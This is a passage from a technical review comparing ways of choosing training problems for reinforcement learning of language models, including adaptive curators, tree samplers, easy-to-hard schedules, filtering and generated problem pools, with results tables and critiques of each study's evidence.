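The curator learns to score problems with large estimates higher, and a limit on each update keeps its scores from changing too fast. Gu and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the curator's total shortfall against the best choices grows no faster than $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $V$ is the total change in the problems' usefulness over those rounds. If usefulness keeps changing at a steady pace, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound, so the guarantee is fairly weak for a model that keeps improving.

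The experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model to compare the curator with uniform sampling, the category bandit, and a method that favours problems with a predicted success rate near 50%. The table gives each method's highest test score (in percent) during the first 100 training steps.

| Test | Uniform | Category bandit | Near 50% | Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
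| Zebra | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

The ARC-1D gain is large, and it was even larger on a harder subset (31.0% against 19.5% for uniform sampling). The AIME gain is nine problems solved instead of seven. Uniform sampling scored higher on MATH500. The curator added about 9% to training time, which is worthwhile if the gains are real. However, Gu and colleagues tested the model every 10 steps and kept the best result, so each score is the highest of about ten noisy measurements.

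### Sharing estimates between related problems

McKenzie and colleagues share evidence between related problems without using a second language model. Before training, they run every problem through the model once and record the model's internal representation of it. A clustering program then repeatedly splits the problems into smaller groups, which gives a tree with single problems at the ends.

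For each problem, the sampler keeps an estimate of how informative the problem is, based on the variance of its rewards, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, with more weight on the more certain ones. To choose a problem, the sampler starts at the top of the tree, draws a random value for each branch from its estimate and uncertainty, and follows the branch with the highest value, repeating this until it reaches a single problem. Estimates become more uncertain for problems the model hasn't tried for a while, which gives those problems a chance of being tried again. Both this tree and MAGELLAN's predictor let an attempt at one goal affect how often the sampler picks related goals, but the tree fixes in advance which problems are related, while MAGELLAN adjusts its representation based on the agent's results.

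In tests on about 17,000 maths problems with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the tree sampler chose about 40% more informative problems than uniform sampling. Accuracy on the training problems rose faster, and training took about as long as with uniform sampling.

A version without the tree, which estimated each problem separately, learned about as fast, so sharing estimates between problems didn't speed up learning. One likely reason is that both versions began with a 136-step pass over the whole data set, which gave every problem a first measurement. The tree did spread practice more evenly over rare kinds of problem.

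No sampler did best on every held-out test. The tree did well on graduate-level science questions, which were unlike the training problems, but less well on several English maths tests. Uniform sampling did best on some individual tests. When McKenzie and colleagues steered the sampler towards training problems that resembled AIME questions, it did better on similar contests, although the training curves hardly changed. Problems can therefore be equally informative without being equally useful for a given test.

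### Fixed schedules from easy to hard

A schedule set in advance avoids all estimation. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, sort problems into four levels and shift practice gradually towards the hard ones. Their Gaussian schedule, part of a method they call E2H, gives level $k$ (numbered from 1 to $K$) at step $t$ of $T$ the weight

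$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x_t - (k-1))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}(K-1).$$

The position $x_t$ moves from the easiest level to the hardest, and $\sigma$ sets how many levels the model practises at once. With $\beta = \sigma = 0.5$, halfway through training the model spends 77% of its practice on medium problems, 17% on hard ones and 6% on easy ones. A second schedule shifts the weights along a cosine curve.

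The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the hard level of each task. Blocksworld is a planning task about restacking blocks.

| Sampler | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over levels | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One level at a time | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian, $\beta=0.25$, $\sigma=0.75$ | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian, $\beta=0.5$, $\sigma=0.5$ | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
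| Gaussian, $\beta=0.75$, $\sigma=0.25$ | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Category bandit | 13.8 | 17.8 | 48.6 |

For their main results, Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three Gaussian settings on each task, which hides how much the choice matters. The setting that more than doubled accuracy on Countdown did much worse than uniform sampling on Blocksworld, so a developer would have to run all three to find out which one works. The uniform baseline is also noisy or unstable, scoring 26.3% on hard Blocksworld problems in one comparison and 21.1% in another. Beating uniform training is weak evidence for a schedule when uniform training makes the model worse, as it did for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose accuracy on hard MATH problems fell from 24.1% before training to 22.0% after.

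Their theory gives conditions under which a curriculum needs fewer samples than training directly on the hard task. It assumes that the best policy for each stage is close to the best policy for the final task, and that direct training needs $m$ times as many samples as the curriculum's last stage, with $m$ greater than 1. They give an example with three stages and $m = 1.8$. With their other example values, the two early stages need 0.26 and 0.51 times as many samples as the last. The whole curriculum therefore needs 1.77 times as many samples as its last stage, against 1.8 for direct training, a saving of under 2%. At $m = 1.7$, the curriculum would need more samples than direct training. Since the theory assumes $m$ instead of deriving it, it doesn't establish whether curricula help in practice.

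*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves, without assuming anything about the difficulty of the problems, that a model improves on standard training when it uses its own performance to choose problems. This holds for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions. The exponential saving is in the number of worked solutions a teacher must provide for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't use worked solutions.

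### Studies that found little benefit

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed schedules on arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty could be controlled exactly. The researchers trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters for the same number of updates under five strategies: uniform sampling, two schedules from easy to hard, and two from hard to easy. They tested the models on problems harder than any in training. No schedule had a consistent advantage. For example, a small Llama model solved 3% of the longest arithmetic problems before training, 27% after uniform training and 28% after an easy-to-hard curriculum.

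This is good evidence that fixed schedules don't raise final accuracy, at least on tasks like these. Mordig and colleagues point out that they didn't measure how fast the models learned or test samplers that adapt to results. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, also found no fixed schedule that was best across reasoning tasks. It reports better results from a sampler that adapts to estimates of how practice at one difficulty level transfers to others.

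The order of the problems may matter less than whether the pool contains easy ones. When Parashar and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on hard Blocksworld problems, it solved no problems at any level. When they trained it on a uniform mix of all four levels, it solved 21% of the hard ones. Uniform sampling from a varied pool already gives the model the easy successes that a curriculum is meant to provide.

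The best-supported benefit of adaptive samplers is faster learning. Gu and colleagues found the category bandit 14 points ahead of uniform sampling on Countdown after 100 steps. Chen and colleagues, using a model of the same size, found it less than one point ahead on familiar Countdown problems after 240 steps. The set-ups differ in several ways, but the results are what one would expect if selection mostly helps a model learn sooner what it would have learned anyway.

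Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, provide a more independent test, because the bandit and uniform sampling were baselines for their own method. They used a fixed pool of generator settings and four random seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent after 200 steps, or after 500 for the dice task, which asks for the probability of a dice roll. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

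| Sampler | Countdown | Sokoban | Decimal arithmetic | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, fixed pool | 44.2 ± 4.0 | 39.5 ± 1.3 | 28.0 ± 2.6 | 31.9 ± 1.5 |
| Category bandit, fixed pool | 40.1 ± 8.1 | 34.3 ± 6.6 | 29.1 ± 4.1 | 33.3 ± 1.2 |
| Regret, fixed pool | 44.3 ± 2.9 | 41.1 ± 3.9 | 27.5 ± 2.9 | 31.2 ± 1.9 |
| Regret, growing pool | 50.9 ± 0.5 | 45.2 ± 1.9 | 34.7 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 6.2 |

The bandit performed about as well as uniform sampling. One possible reason is that Faro and colleagues divide advantages by the mean absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation, so that every informative problem produces an update of the same size. If the bandit's payoff used these advantages, it would be 1 whether a problem was solved once or four times in eight attempts, and the bandit could no longer favour problems of intermediate difficulty.

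### Filtering, and success rates from eight attempts

A simpler alternative is to discard every problem whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect and draw replacements until the batch is full. The discarded solutions have no effect on a GRPO update, so for a fixed number of attempts, filtering mainly concentrates the same useful problems in fewer updates. Faro and colleagues gave filtering the same 256,000 attempts as the other samplers on the dice task, and it scored 25.4%, no better than uniform sampling. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed filtering as many attempts as it needed, the model learned quickly per update, but training took much more wall-clock time and the model did poorly on rarer kinds of problem.

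Filtering did better in Parashar and colleagues' experiments. On medium MATH problems, it reached 63.3%, compared with 61.6% for uniform sampling and 62.5% for the Gaussian schedule. Combining filtering with the schedule reached 64.4%. On medium Blocksworld problems, the schedule alone reached 95.3%, compared with 89.3% for filtering alone. Filtering can therefore compete with a curriculum, provided that extra attempts take little compute.

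Eight attempts also give a poor estimate of a success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points. If it is 10%, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts fail, and a filter then discards a problem that the model could have learned from. A category bandit largely avoids this noise, because a batch of 256 problems in three categories gives each category almost 700 attempts. Samplers that score single problems have to pool results across problems or use old estimates. In the data set of McKenzie and colleagues, a problem that came up once per pass would have a success-rate estimate up to 136 updates old.

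### Making new problems

The growing pool in the last row of the *Frontier Learning* table made far more difference than any way of choosing from a fixed pool. Faro and colleagues used programs that generate unlimited problems from a few settings, such as the number of dice and of faces. Their sampler scores each problem by one minus its success rate, or zero if every attempt failed, and averages the scores for each combination of settings. With eight attempts per problem, the expected score is highest at a true success rate of about 26%, so the sampler favours somewhat harder problems than $p(1-p)$ does. It often changes one setting of a high-scoring combination slightly and adds the result to the pool. It also tries some combinations at random.

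On the dice task, every model trained on a fixed pool stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, while the model with a growing pool kept improving to the end. It solved 73% of the hard problems, compared with under 6% for the others. Overall accuracy was 33.5% when the pool grew only by adding random new combinations, 47.1% when it grew by making small changes to combinations picked uniformly (with wide variation between seeds), and 62.5% when it grew by making small changes to high-scoring ones. Choosing by score raised accuracy by about 15 points when the sampler could build on its choices, but made almost no difference when the pool was fixed. The method needs a generator with adjustable settings, which exists for dice and number puzzles but not for most competition maths.
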